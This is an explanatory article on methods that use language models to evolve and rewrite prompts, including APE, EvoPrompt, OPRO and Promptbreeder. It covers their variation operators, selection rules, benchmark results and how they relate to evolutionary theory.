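# Prompt evolution by language models: methods, evolutionary dynamics and inherited instructions

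## Prompts as programs that a language model can rewrite

In prompt evolution, a language model rewrites the instructions given to a language model, and a scoring rule selects the versions that work best. The methods are based on evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by copying, altering and selecting candidates, in this case pieces of ordinary text. Early systems, from 2022 and 2023, aimed to raise scores on tests of arithmetic and reasoning. The idea has since spread to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps with tools and memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prompt rewriting as one of several ways these agents change their own behaviour.

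### What a prompt does

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given any text. It produces an answer by adding one fragment after another. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed. A prompt is text that the model receives before or together with its input, and that changes what the model does without changing its weights. A system prompt sets a system's role and rules for all its tasks. The operator writes it once, and it precedes whatever the user types. Usama and Chang (2026) write in *The System Prompt Illusion* that every commercial deployment of a large language model begins with a system prompt.

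Suppose a user types only the numbers 32 and 22. If the system prompt reads "Add the two inputs", the right output is 54. If it reads "Subtract the second number from the first number", the right output is 10. The user's message and the model's weights are the same in both cases. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) tested instructions with almost exactly this wording on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, placing each one directly before the input. The model scored 100% on both tasks.

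This works because the network computes the probability of an output given both the prompt and the input. Its weights determine how it transforms this text into intermediate values, called activations, so changing the prompt changes the activations. Usama and Chang compared the activations of 17 models with and without various system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, persona instructions noticeably altered about half of the network's layers on average, formatting instructions altered 44%, and safety instructions altered only 7%.

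*Learning without training* (2025) gives a more mathematical account, treating the effect of context as an implicit change of weights. The network behaves as if some of its weights had been adjusted, although the stored weights stay the same. In a simplified setting, the implied adjustment equals exactly one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the underlying result to more realistic networks and checked it on small linear regression tasks. These results are still far from explaining how a deployed model follows an English sentence, but they help explain how a fixed network can behave like a retrained one while a given text is in its context.

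Text that is irrelevant to the task can have a surprisingly large effect on a model's accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine models the same school mathematics problems and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between each model's worst and best date of the year, accuracy differed by 7.75 percentage points on average, and by 14.42 points for the most sensitive model. These figures compare the extremes of a whole year, so they overstate the difference one should expect between two ordinary dates. In a separate analysis of multiple-choice tests, no date was consistently better across models or datasets. The date behaved like noise, which is a problem for any method that tries many prompts and keeps the top scorer.

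In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrases of one system prompt changed a small model's accuracy on competition mathematics only modestly. Some differences in accuracy do follow the content of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that components asking for step-by-step reasoning were associated with higher accuracy, and components prescribing a role or a style with lower accuracy. Role and style components sometimes led models to favour the requested style over answering the question. The associations with accuracy come from a regression across many prompts, so their cause is less certain.

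### The program and the machine

Zhou and colleagues describe language models as "black-box computers that execute programs specified by natural language instructions". In this comparison, the weights are the machine and the prompt is the program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) gives the comparison some theoretical support by proving that there is a single finite Transformer (the network design behind most language models) that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The proof does not show that any particular trained model can do this, and a person who wants a certain behaviour still has to find the prompt.

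Finding a good prompt is hard. A programmer can often predict what code will do by reading it, but the quality of an instruction shows only when a model runs it. The same prompt may also work differently on different models. When Zhou and colleagues took instructions that their method had found for InstructGPT and gave them to GPT-3, an older model with less training in following instructions, performance dropped significantly. It also dropped when they gave InstructGPT the instructions found for GPT-3. GPT-3 did best with odd-looking prompts it had generated itself, which outperformed the ones people had written.

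Prompts have the advantage of being written in language, so a language model can write its own programs. Ren and colleagues formalise this by describing an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. An agent can edit Σ while θ stays constant. Such edits are usually faster than retraining and easier to reverse, and they can still change the agent's behaviour a good deal.

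### Automatic Prompt Engineer and its plateau

Zhou and colleagues showed with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) that a language model could write useful instructions with very little human help. The model infers an instruction from examples of a task. For each task, the researchers put five input-output pairs, such as singular nouns with their plurals, into a template. The template describes someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then lists the pairs and ends mid-sentence with "The instruction was", and the model's continuation is used as a candidate instruction.

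APE samples many continuations to build a pool of candidate instructions, 50 by default. It then gives each candidate to the target model with fresh examples and records how often the output is correct. Formally, it looks for the instruction ρ with the highest expected score f(ρ, Q, A) over questions Q and their correct answers A. To save computation, it first tests all candidates on a small set of examples, then tests only the promising ones on more and selects the one with the highest score.

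On each of 24 simple language tasks, the winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones. Their mean accuracy over the middle half of the results was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human prompts. APE also matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17 of 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating this process of writing and selecting instructions. In each round, they discarded the low scorers, asked the model for variations on the survivors that kept the same meaning, and scored the new pool. The pool as a whole improved, but its best instruction tended to stay the same, and quality seemed to level off after three rounds. On six tasks, iteration gave a marginal gain where plain APE had fallen short of human prompts and performed about the same as plain APE elsewhere. The researchers left iteration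 out of the default method.

A year later, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) set out to overcome this plateau in *Promptbreeder*. They attributed it to a loss of diversity and proposed an evolutionary algorithm that keeps its candidates varied. That diagnosis is plausible, since a request to preserve an instruction's meaning keeps the search close to where it began. But the tasks may be partly responsible. The main example of the plateau comes from converting sentences into the passive voice, where APE's best instruction already scored 100%, so further rounds could not have raised the score. The plateau is good evidence about cautious rewording on easy tasks but weaker evidence about repeated rewriting in general, and the small gains on the harder tasks support this reading.

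### The vocabulary of evolution

Later methods borrowed more heavily from evolutionary algorithms, whose terms are easiest to learn from a real set of prompts. Zhou and colleagues list InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, when its answer begins with different phrases. It solved 17.7% of the problems with no added phrase, 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof", 57.5% with "Let's think", 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically", and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step".

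Treat the four phrases as a population, the set of candidates alive at one time. The percentage beside each phrase is its fitness. Selection is the rule that decides which candidates stay: it might keep the two best and discard the others. Mutation makes a new candidate by altering one parent, for instance when a model rewords "Let's think step by step". Crossover makes one from two parents, and could here yield something like "Let's think logically, one step at a time". A full round of scoring, selecting and rewriting is a generation, and a prompt together with all its descendants forms a lineage. (APE did find a better phrase for MultiArith, a longer relative of "Let's think step by step" that scored 82.0%. It got there by searching for openings that made correct worked solutions more probable, without any crossing of parents.)

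Biologists separate the genotype, the inherited material, from the phenotype, the traits an organism shows. Fernando and colleagues call the task-prompt, the text whose score the algorithm measures, a genotype. The phenotype is then the behaviour of a model given that prompt. A computer copies the text exactly, but the algorithm selects prompts by the behaviour they produce. A model may give the same answers to two differently worded prompts, and InstructGPT and GPT-3 may answer differently when given the same prompt.

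In an optimiser such as APE, "fitness" means the score used to select which prompts survive, whereas in biology it means something closer to the expected number of copies an individual leaves. The two meanings agree when an algorithm copies its high-scoring prompts. Outside such an algorithm, a prompt may spread because people find it convenient to paste, regardless of its test score.

Evolutionary algorithms imitate evolution by natural selection, which biologists have tried to define in general terms. The best-known short definition, from the geneticist Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), has three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ in their form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity). Individuals with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates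 (differential reproduction).

Lewontin deliberately kept these conditions general. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also don't require a shortage of anything. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and Lewontin's examples range from molecules before the origin of life to whole ecosystems. Researchers dispute how exact such verbal definitions are, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, asks whether they are only rough approximations.

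### Who rewrites what, and for whom

The phrase "a model that rewrites prompts" covers three arrangements, which differ in who reads the rewritten prompt and what can be measured about it.

A model can improve a prompt for its own task. Fernando and colleagues write the basic step as P′ = LLM(M + P), where P is a task-prompt, which explains how to solve a kind of problem, and M is a mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The plus sign joins the two texts, and the model's continuation is the new task-prompt P′. The same model then does the task using P′, and its performance determines the score for P′.

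A model can also write prompts for other agents, such as a helper that does part of a job or a successor that takes over later. These agents may have different weights from the writer, and a prompt that works with one model may fail with another, as the trouble with moving instructions between InstructGPT and GPT-3 shows. The writer is also no longer guaranteed a score, so it can't tell whether its instructions helped unless somebody measures the other agent's performance and reports it back.

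Finally, a model can rewrite the rewriting instructions, as in Promptbreeder. The formula has the same form, M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is a hyper-mutation-prompt, an instruction for improving mutation-prompts. Ren and colleagues describe a related system, metaTextGrad, in which a model revises the prompts of the optimiser itself. More generally, they distinguish skills that act on a task from "meta-level" skills that act on the agent's own configuration. A mutation-prompt does not solve arithmetic problems itself, so its quality can be measured only indirectly, through the task-prompts that result from it, perhaps several generations later.

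## Variation: how a language model makes new prompts from old ones

Selection can only choose among existing prompts, so prompt evolution also needs a way to make new ones. Evolutionary algorithms do this with a variation operator, a procedure that takes one or more existing candidates and returns a changed one. Traditional operators change candidates at random, whereas prompt evolution uses a language model, whose rewrites are nearly always readable sentences.

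### Why random edits fail

"Let's think step by step" contains 19 letters. Replacing one of them at random can produce 475 different strings, and replacing two can produce more than 100,000. Almost all of these contain misspellings, such as "Let's thonk step by step". A language model may well understand a prompt with one misspelling, but the instruction is then the same as before. Enough random replacements to change the instruction's meaning would almost certainly turn the text into gibberish. Random changes to whole words have a similar problem. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, point out that conventional operators tend to alter each element of a sequence independently, although the words of a coherent instruction depend on one another.

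Researchers met this difficulty much earlier in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) calls character-level mutation of code very naive, because the number of possible edits explodes. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) note in *Evolution through Large Models* that small edits to code often have large effects. Changing a single symbol can completely change what a program does, whereas a slight adjustment to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Human programmers avoid this problem by making several coordinated changes with a purpose.

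Lehman and colleagues therefore used a model that imitates programmers' edits. It was trained on code changes from the code-storage site GitHub, each saved with a short message describing the change. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes a plausible edit.

They compared this operator with random mutation on a short function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the divisor from two to three. Each operator had to repair the function in a single edit. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The model could fix all five, and its success rate fell noticeably only when the fifth was added.

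The test favors the model, since programmers often correct misnamed variables. But the exponential fall would affect any change that needs several parts to be right together, such as rewording an instruction. A more recent paper, *EvoMO-SR* (2026), reports a similar result for a system that evolves mathematical formulas. Replacing the language model's mutations with random ones made the formulas less accurate, although the results were averaged over only five runs on two datasets.

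A language model can make new prompts from old ones without being trained on edits. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) listed several parent texts one after another and let an ordinary language model continue the list. Because the model predicts what comes next, it tends to add another text of the same kind, which becomes the child. The technique worked on sentences, formulas, Python code, binary strings and prompts for image generators.

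Meyerson and colleagues also give a definition that covers all of these operators. An operator g takes a set of parents X and draws a child x from a probability distribution that depends on them, written x ~ g(X). This is mutation if there is one parent and crossover if there are two or more.

### EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm

EvoPrompt applies this idea to prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the operator. Guo and colleagues built one version from a genetic algorithm and another from differential evolution, both standard methods in evolutionary computation. Each version starts from a population of N prompts, some written by people and some by a model, and scores them on a development set, a group of examples reserved for comparing candidates.

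In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested short prompts with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 79.9% of the problems with "Break this down.", 71.8% with "Let's think step by step.", 60.8% with "Let's solve the problem." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together."

The genetic algorithm draws two parents at random, favoring prompts with higher scores. The chance of drawing prompt i is its share of the population's total score, pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼsⱼ. The four scores add up to 273, so "Break this down." has a 29% chance on the first draw and "Let's solve the problem together." has a 22% chance. These chances are close because dividing by the total does little to separate scores that are all fairly high.

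Suppose the two prompts drawn are "Let's think step by step." and "Let's solve the problem together." The model first crosses them by writing a prompt that combines parts of each. The result could be "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which Yang and colleagues scored in a separate study. In EvoPrompt, the model would then mutate the result by rewording part of it, and the algorithm would score the final version.

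Without that last rewording, the combined prompt scored 49.4%, more than ten points below the worse parent. The algorithm produces N children, pools them with the N existing prompts and keeps the best N, so it would discard this child immediately, even though the prompt is fluent and sensible.

### EvoPrompt's differential evolution

Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. To look for a replacement for an existing solution x, the algorithm takes three others, a, b and c, and computes y = a + F(b − c), where F is a scaling factor. It then builds a child by taking some components from x and the rest from y. The child replaces x if it scores higher.

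Nobody can subtract one sentence from another, so Guo and colleagues turned each operation into an instruction for the model. With the same four prompts, let x be "Let's solve the problem." The process then has five steps:

1. The model finds where two randomly chosen prompts differ. "Let's think step by step." and "Let's solve the problem together." share the word "Let's" and differ in the rest.
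2. It mutates only the differing parts, perhaps into "reason in small stages" and "find the answer as a team".
3. It combines these with the best prompt in the population, which could give "Break this down and reason in small stages."
4. It crosses the result with x, which could give "Let's break the problem down and reason in small stages."
5. The algorithm scores this child. If it beats 60.8%, it replaces "Let's solve the problem."; otherwise the old prompt stays.

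The rewordings in steps 2 to 4 are illustrations and have no measured scores. A child prompt here competes only with the prompt it was built on, whereas in the genetic algorithm it competes with the whole pool.

Guo and colleagues leave the shared parts alone because they expect wording shared by several good prompts to be useful. Two prompts can also share wording because they descend from the same ancestor, or because many English instructions begin with "Let's". Still, the rule helped on Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where accuracy fell from 75.55% to 69.87% when the model could mutate everything. Accuracy fell by about the same amount when a random prompt replaced the best one in step 3. On a text simplification task, each change made less than half a point of difference.

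### What EvoPrompt achieved

The full evaluation covered 31 datasets: seven for classification, one for summarising text, one for simplifying text, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Guo and colleagues evolved prompts for Alpaca-7b, a small open model, and for GPT-3.5.

Differential evolution reached an average accuracy of 77.05% on the classification tasks with Alpaca, compared with 76.25% for the genetic algorithm and 73.80% for APE. The gains over human instructions were very uneven, and were largest where the human prompt had failed badly. On Subj, differential evolution raised accuracy from 49.75%, about what guessing would give, to 75.55%. On SST-2, which involves sorting film reviews into positive and negative, it raised accuracy only from 93.68% to 94.75%.

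On BIG-Bench Hard, both versions found prompts that beat "Let's think step by step" on all 22 tasks with GPT-3.5. Differential evolution gained 3.5 points on average and 25 at most, while the genetic algorithm gained 2.5 on average and 15 at most. The researchers drew the development examples for these tasks from the test set and ran the GPT-3.5 searches with a single random seed, so the one-point gap in average gain is weak evidence that differential evolution is better.

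The choice of parents mattered little. When Guo and colleagues drew parents for the genetic algorithm at random, its score fell from 49.91 to 48.67 on a five-way sentiment task and from 46.43 to 46.32 on text simplification. This fits the worked example, where prompts had nearly even odds of being chosen as parents. The algorithm still discarded low scorers after each round, and the test didn't measure how much that step contributed.

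### OPRO: a new prompt from a scored list

Yang and colleagues gave the model much more to work with. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), has no separate steps for crossing and mutating. At each step a model called the optimiser reads a long text, the meta-prompt, and writes a new prompt. The meta-prompt has three parts:

- a list of up to 20 of the best prompts so far, each with its score, running from the lowest to the highest;
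- a few sample problems with their answers, marked to show where the new prompt will go;
- an instruction to write a new prompt, unlike any on the list, that will score as well as it can.

At each step, the optimiser answers eight times, giving one new prompt per answer. A second model, the scorer, tries each prompt on a fixed sample of training problems, which for GSM8K was 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 problems. The new prompts join the list with their scores, and the lowest-scoring prompts drop off. A default run has 200 steps, so the scorer answers about 400,000 questions.

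The best-known run began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. The optimiser produced "Let's break it down!" at step 4 (71.3%) and "Let's do the math!" at step 6 (78.2%). At step 107 it wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this prompt PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% with no instruction. Most of the improvement came in the first six steps, and the next hundred added about two points.

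The size of the gain depended heavily on the scorer. The PaLM 2-L in this run had not been trained to follow instructions, and its answer began with the evolved phrase. With text-bison, a related model that had been trained to follow instructions, the best OPRO prompt reached 68.5%, only four points above "Let's think step by step." On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO's prompts beat that phrase by more than five points on 19 of 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

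Yang and colleagues tested whether the scored history was responsible. They asked the optimiser for 50 new prompts at once, showing it only the starting prompt ("Let's solve the problem"), its score and some sample problems. None of the 50 beat the starting prompt. The step-by-step procedure had found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after fewer than 50 prompts. In other tests, the optimiser did worse when the list was in order but had no scores, and when the order was random or reversed. Models tend to imitate text near the end of their input, which may be why putting the best prompts last helped.

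OPRO made large gains through repeated rewriting, whereas APE plateaued after three rounds. Unlike APE's operator, OPRO's optimiser did not have to preserve a prompt's meaning, and it had information about which earlier attempts had worked. Because both conditions changed together, along with the models and tasks, the comparison can't show which of the two mattered more. OPRO's gains do suggest that APE's plateau is not a general limit of repeated rewriting.

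Yang and colleagues also ran EvoPrompt on GSM8K, with GPT-3.5 as the optimiser. OPRO improved steadily, while both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse. The starting population was only two generic phrases, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." EvoPrompt's operators don't include sample problems, so the optimiser had almost no information about the task. On a sports reasoning task, where the starting prompts at least mentioned sport, the differential evolution version found better prompts, though less steadily than OPRO. The comparison mainly shows that EvoPrompt depends on informative starting prompts.

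### Weaker optimisers and good refiners

The 2023 experiments used commercial models that were large for the time, and all of them could serve as optimisers. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, each serving as both optimiser and scorer.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Best OPRO prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.26% | 29.81% |
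| Mistral 7B | 37.52% | 32.13% |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.75% | 31.24% |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.35% | 27.98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29% | 76.92% |

OPRO beat the standard phrase on LLaMa-2-7b, the smallest model, and Gemini-Pro, the most capable, but lost to it on Mistral 7B and the two larger LLaMa models. Its best prompt for both LLaMa-2-7b and LLaMa-2-70b was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school arithmetic. Its best prompt for Gemini-Pro was longer and mentioned "grade school mathematical problems". An evolutionary search can only score the prompts its variation operator produces, and the three models on which OPRO lost apparently failed to write any as good as a phrase people already knew.

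OPRO's result on LLaMa-2-13b also depended heavily on the wording of the meta-prompt, ranging from 10.39% to 31.24% across four versions of its instructions. A person therefore still has to find good wording, but for the meta-prompt instead of the task prompt. The search took 21 hours with Gemini-Pro, compared with four hours to evaluate the standard phrase. Because each model both wrote the prompts and solved the maths problems, these comparisons don't fully separate the effects of poor prompt writing from those of poor problem solving.

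*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more controlled study, which ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Two of the tasks were to improve prompts for GPT-4o mini, one for summarising dialogues and one for simplifying text. Every model had the same starting population and selection rules.

A model's ability to solve a task directly partly explained its success as an optimiser, but models with similar ability often got very different results. The good optimisers behaved as "local refiners" that made frequent small improvements to candidates that already worked. The weaker ones produced many novel candidates that drifted away from the good candidates. Average novelty did not predict the final score.

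The strongest predictor of a model's final score was how often it beat the best score so far, but the two are closely related, since a run with many improvements will usually end well. A result about single rewrites is more informative. Models that made bigger changes to parent prompts tended to finish with lower scores, but this association vanished once the analysis included how often a child prompt beat its parents. Bigger changes seem to lower final scores because they produce improvements less often.

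The researchers also intervened by giving part of the rewriting to a weaker refiner. Results got sharply worse on route planning and on packing items into bins, but the effect on prompt optimisation was weaker and less consistent, so the general conclusion is less secure for prompts. The 15 models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken.

### Whether OPRO is evolution

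In EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm, each child has two known parents, so one can draw a family tree. Differential evolution complicates the tree because a child draws on up to four prompts. OPRO gives the optimiser as many as 20 earlier prompts at once, and any of them may have contributed to the new one.

Under Meyerson and colleagues' definition, OPRO's operator counts as crossover with up to 20 parents, because it draws a child from a distribution that depends on a set of earlier candidates. Their table of systems that combine evolution with generative models puts OPRO and EvoPrompt in the same category, "instructed mutation". Estimation of distribution algorithms are an older precedent. They build a statistical model of the good candidates and sample new ones from it. Researchers in evolutionary computation study these algorithms as part of their field, although a new candidate has no particular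 parents.

Yang and colleagues distinguish OPRO from methods that edit a given prompt. Their optimiser can write anything that might score well and need not imitate an earlier prompt. In practice, the new prompts did resemble the old ones. When a run began with an empty prompt and "The answer is", most of the later prompts were also phrases that could begin a sentence, such as "Here you go:" and "Let's do it:". Once a much better prompt appeared, the optimiser produced others like it, and these gradually replaced the weaker ones on the list.

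OPRO has a population, variation and selection, and its new prompts take on features of the existing pool. But it has no definite relation between a parent and its offspring, and Lewontin's condition of heredity is a correlation between the two. Treating all 20 listed prompts as parents and averaging over them would not be enough to measure this correlation within a single step. All eight new prompts come from the same list, so differences between parents can't explain the differences among them. An experimenter would have to compare steps or runs with different lists. Alternatively, they could remove one prompt from the list, sample again many times, and see how the output changes. Doing this for each prompt would show how much it contributes, but would take considerable computation.

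OPRO reasonably counts as evolutionary in the broad sense that algorithm designers use. But it is a poor test case for questions about lineages, because almost every prompt could count as a descendant of almost every earlier one that reached the list. Methods that make each new prompt from one or two known parents give much clearer evidence.

### Blind, guided and score-informed variation

The operators in these systems differ in what information can influence the changes they make. Variation is blind when the chance of a change does not depend on whether it would help, even if some changes are more likely than others. The random mutations in Lehman and colleagues' bug test were blind because they were no more likely to correct a variable name than to damage one.

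Variation is guided when the operator uses knowledge of what a sensible change looks like. In EvoPrompt, this knowledge comes from GPT-3.5, which was trained on a great deal of human writing, so its rewrites tend to be plausible instructions. The scores affect which prompts GPT-3.5 receives, but its input does not include the scores. A designer can also guide the size of a change. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, trained a model to make mutations of low, medium or high strength on request.

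Variation is score-informed when the operator is also given earlier candidates' results. OPRO is the clearest example, and GEPA, a later prompt optimiser, adds written reflection on what went wrong. A prompt produced this way can still have a single parent. Under one of the mutation instructions in *LEVI* (2026), a system for evolutionary search with smaller models, the model receives the current best prompt and must rewrite it to score higher and be "richer and more specific". If the model complies, prompts will tend to grow longer and more detailed over the generations, whether or not detail improves the score. Methods can also mix these kinds of variation, as Promptbreeder does by choosing among several operators during a run.

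With blind variation, any steady improvement must come from selection. A guided operator can improve the candidates before selection, which makes the search faster but its results harder to interpret. The effect of guidance alone varies. APE got useful prompts from a single round of sampling, but the 50 prompts in OPRO's one-step test brought no improvement.

Guidance can also narrow the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate short programs for an agent moving around a grid. They accepted every valid result and mutated it again, for 300 steps, without scoring. They reduced each program to a skeleton of its control flow to separate structural changes from minor substitutions, such as "left" for "right".

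A typical chain of model mutations visited only about 10 different skeletons in 300 steps. Random mutation, which replaced a random part of the program with a new random part, visited 143 on average. Many of the model chains settled into short cycles, and some alternated between the same two programs for most of the run. There was no selection, so the repetition must have come from the models and their instructions.

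The number of skeletons visited depended heavily on both the instruction and the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited fewer than two skeletons per chain on average when the instruction was "Generate a program with a small mutation applied". It visited 140, almost as many as random mutation, when the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications". Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on a single skeleton in some conditions, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning enabled reached 225 in its most varied chain. The comparison between models is tentative because each model ran only once with each of four instructions.

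Prompts in ordinary English may behave differently from programs in a tiny artificial language. Fewer skeletons are also not necessarily bad, since the better optimisers in the 15-model study concentrated their search too. But they concentrated it around high-scoring candidates, while these chains converged with no scores to guide them. Gurkan and colleagues also found that instructions with nearly the same meaning could produce very different amounts of variety. They suggest running such chains without selection to find out which instructions keep a search exploring.

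## Prompts that rewrite the instructions for rewriting

The wording of a rewriting instruction can determine whether a search succeeds, as the tests of OPRO's meta-prompt and the chains of grid programs showed. In both cases, people wrote the instruction and kept it fixed for the whole run. Promptbreeder instead evolves its rewriting instructions in the same population as the prompts they rewrite.

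### What self-reference means

Promptbreeder rewrites a task-prompt P using a mutation-prompt M, as P′ = LLM(M + P), and rewrites M using a hyper-mutation-prompt H, as M′ = LLM(H + M). H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". If M is "Make a variant of the prompt.", the model might return something like "Rewrite the prompt so that each step is clear." The program immediately applies the new mutation-prompt to the task-prompt, so the whole operation is P′ = LLM(LLM(H + M) + P).

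A search is self-referential in a narrow sense if it alters its own procedure for making changes and then uses the altered procedure. Promptbreeder qualifies because it uses the rewritten instruction, M′, to produce task-prompts. EvoPrompt and OPRO don't, because their rewriting instructions never change during a run.

Fernando and colleagues use "self-referential" in a wider sense, which covers any path by which part of the system influences itself through a process that depends on its own state. For example, task-prompts shape the model's worked solutions, and one operator writes new task-prompts from those solutions. By that standard OPRO is self-referential too, since each prompt on its list influences later ones. The narrow sense is more useful for asking whether a search gets better at finding good prompts as it runs.

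Even in the narrow sense, the self-reference is shallow. Promptbreeder adds one level to ordinary prompt evolution. H rewrites the mutation-prompt M, but nothing rewrites H, which is a sentence that the researchers wrote. Promptbreeder also never applies a mutation-prompt to itself, which would be M′ = LLM(M + M).

### Units and tournaments

Promptbreeder evolves bundles of text called units. Each unit normally has two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives a question with the first task-prompt and writes its reasoning. It then receives that reasoning with the second task-prompt and gives a final answer. In some runs, a unit also includes two or three worked solutions as examples, and these evolve too.

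The user supplies a short problem description, which for GSM8K was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Fernando and colleagues wrote 56 mutation-prompts and 39 "thinking styles". The mutation-prompts range from "How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?" to "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The thinking styles give general advice on solving problems, such as simplifying them or breaking them into parts.

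The program makes a starting task-prompt by joining a random mutation-prompt and a random thinking style to the problem description and having the model continue the text. For GSM8K, these prompts included "Draw a diagram representing the problem.", "Do NOT use words to write your answer." and a recommendation to work with other people.

The population has 50 units. Each generation then has three steps:

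1. The program sorts the units into 25 random pairs.
2. It scores both units in each pair on 100 questions sampled from the training set.
3. It keeps the unit with the higher score, and overwrites the other with a mutated copy of the winner.

This binary tournament replaces half the population in every generation. A typical run lasted 20 to 30 generations and took 1,000 to 2,000 scorings, or 100,000 to 200,000 questions. When the scores stopped rising, the researchers tested the best unit from the whole run on separate questions.

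### Nine operators

For each copy, the program draws one mutation operator at random, with equal chances. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes. (Their descriptions add up to ten procedures, probably because one of them applies only to units with worked examples.)

Direct mutation has two forms. First-order mutation applies the basic formula P′ = LLM(M + P), where M is the unit's own mutation-prompt and P is its existing task-prompt. Zero-order mutation ignores the existing task-prompt and gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:". The first hint becomes the new task-prompt, which allows a lineage that has drifted away from the problem to return to it.

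Three operators give the model a list of earlier task-prompts to continue. One lists the current population in random order, leaving out near-duplicates. Another lists the same prompts in order of fitness and adds the unit's mutation-prompt. The third lists the best prompts from the unit's own lineage, oldest first. In preliminary trials, PaLM 2-L tended to copy entries when the list included their scores, so the researchers left the scores out. In OPRO, though, including scores helped. The fitness-ordered list runs from worst to best, but the researchers labeled it as running from best to worst because new prompts otherwise came out too similar to the last entry.

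Hyper-mutation changes the mutation-prompt and immediately applies the new one to the task-prompt. The first-order operator revises the mutation-prompt using the hyper-mutation prompt H. The zero-order operator has the model write a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a random thinking style.

The fourth class is named after Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Its one operator has the model infer the instruction from worked solutions that led to correct answers, much as APE does with input-output pairs.

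In the last class of mutation, the task-prompt produced by any other mutation has a 10% chance of being replaced by one from another unit, usually a high-scoring one. Mutation-prompts never move between units in this way. Units with worked examples also swap old examples for new ones.

The temperature, which controls how random the model's rewriting is, also evolves. It starts between 1 and 2 for each unit and shifts by up to 0.2 with each copy.

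### Results on PaLM 2-L

The results date from 2023 and mostly concern school mathematics. On GSM8K, Promptbreeder's best prompt without examples scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's "Take a deep breath" prompt. Promptbreeder's prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. PaLM 2-L generated a continuation of its prompt, and a worked solution would naturally follow that heading.

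Other winning prompts were equally odd. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second task-prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." On SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the first was "visualise solve number". In runs with worked examples, task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. Fernando and colleagues explain that the examples largely determined the score, so the wording of the task-prompts mattered less.

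The gains were larger on some other tests. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Promptbreeder scored 62.2% and APE's prompt scored 45.7%. But Promptbreeder searched separately on each dataset, while APE's prompt came from a search on MultiArith and GSM8K, which gave Promptbreeder an advantage on all the others.

For hate-speech classification, Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts with definitions and criteria. They scored 89%, compared with 80% for the instruction "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The search clearly added useful content here, which is harder to argue for the prompt "SOLUTION".

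Promptbreeder also kept improving for longer than APE. In a run where the task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, fitness increased considerably over 2,000 evaluations. This supports the claim that APE's three-round plateau is avoidable, but the two methods differ in so many ways that the run can't show which differences helped. When a run got stuck, the researchers could also restore variety in other ways, such as putting 50 random characters in front of the prompt.

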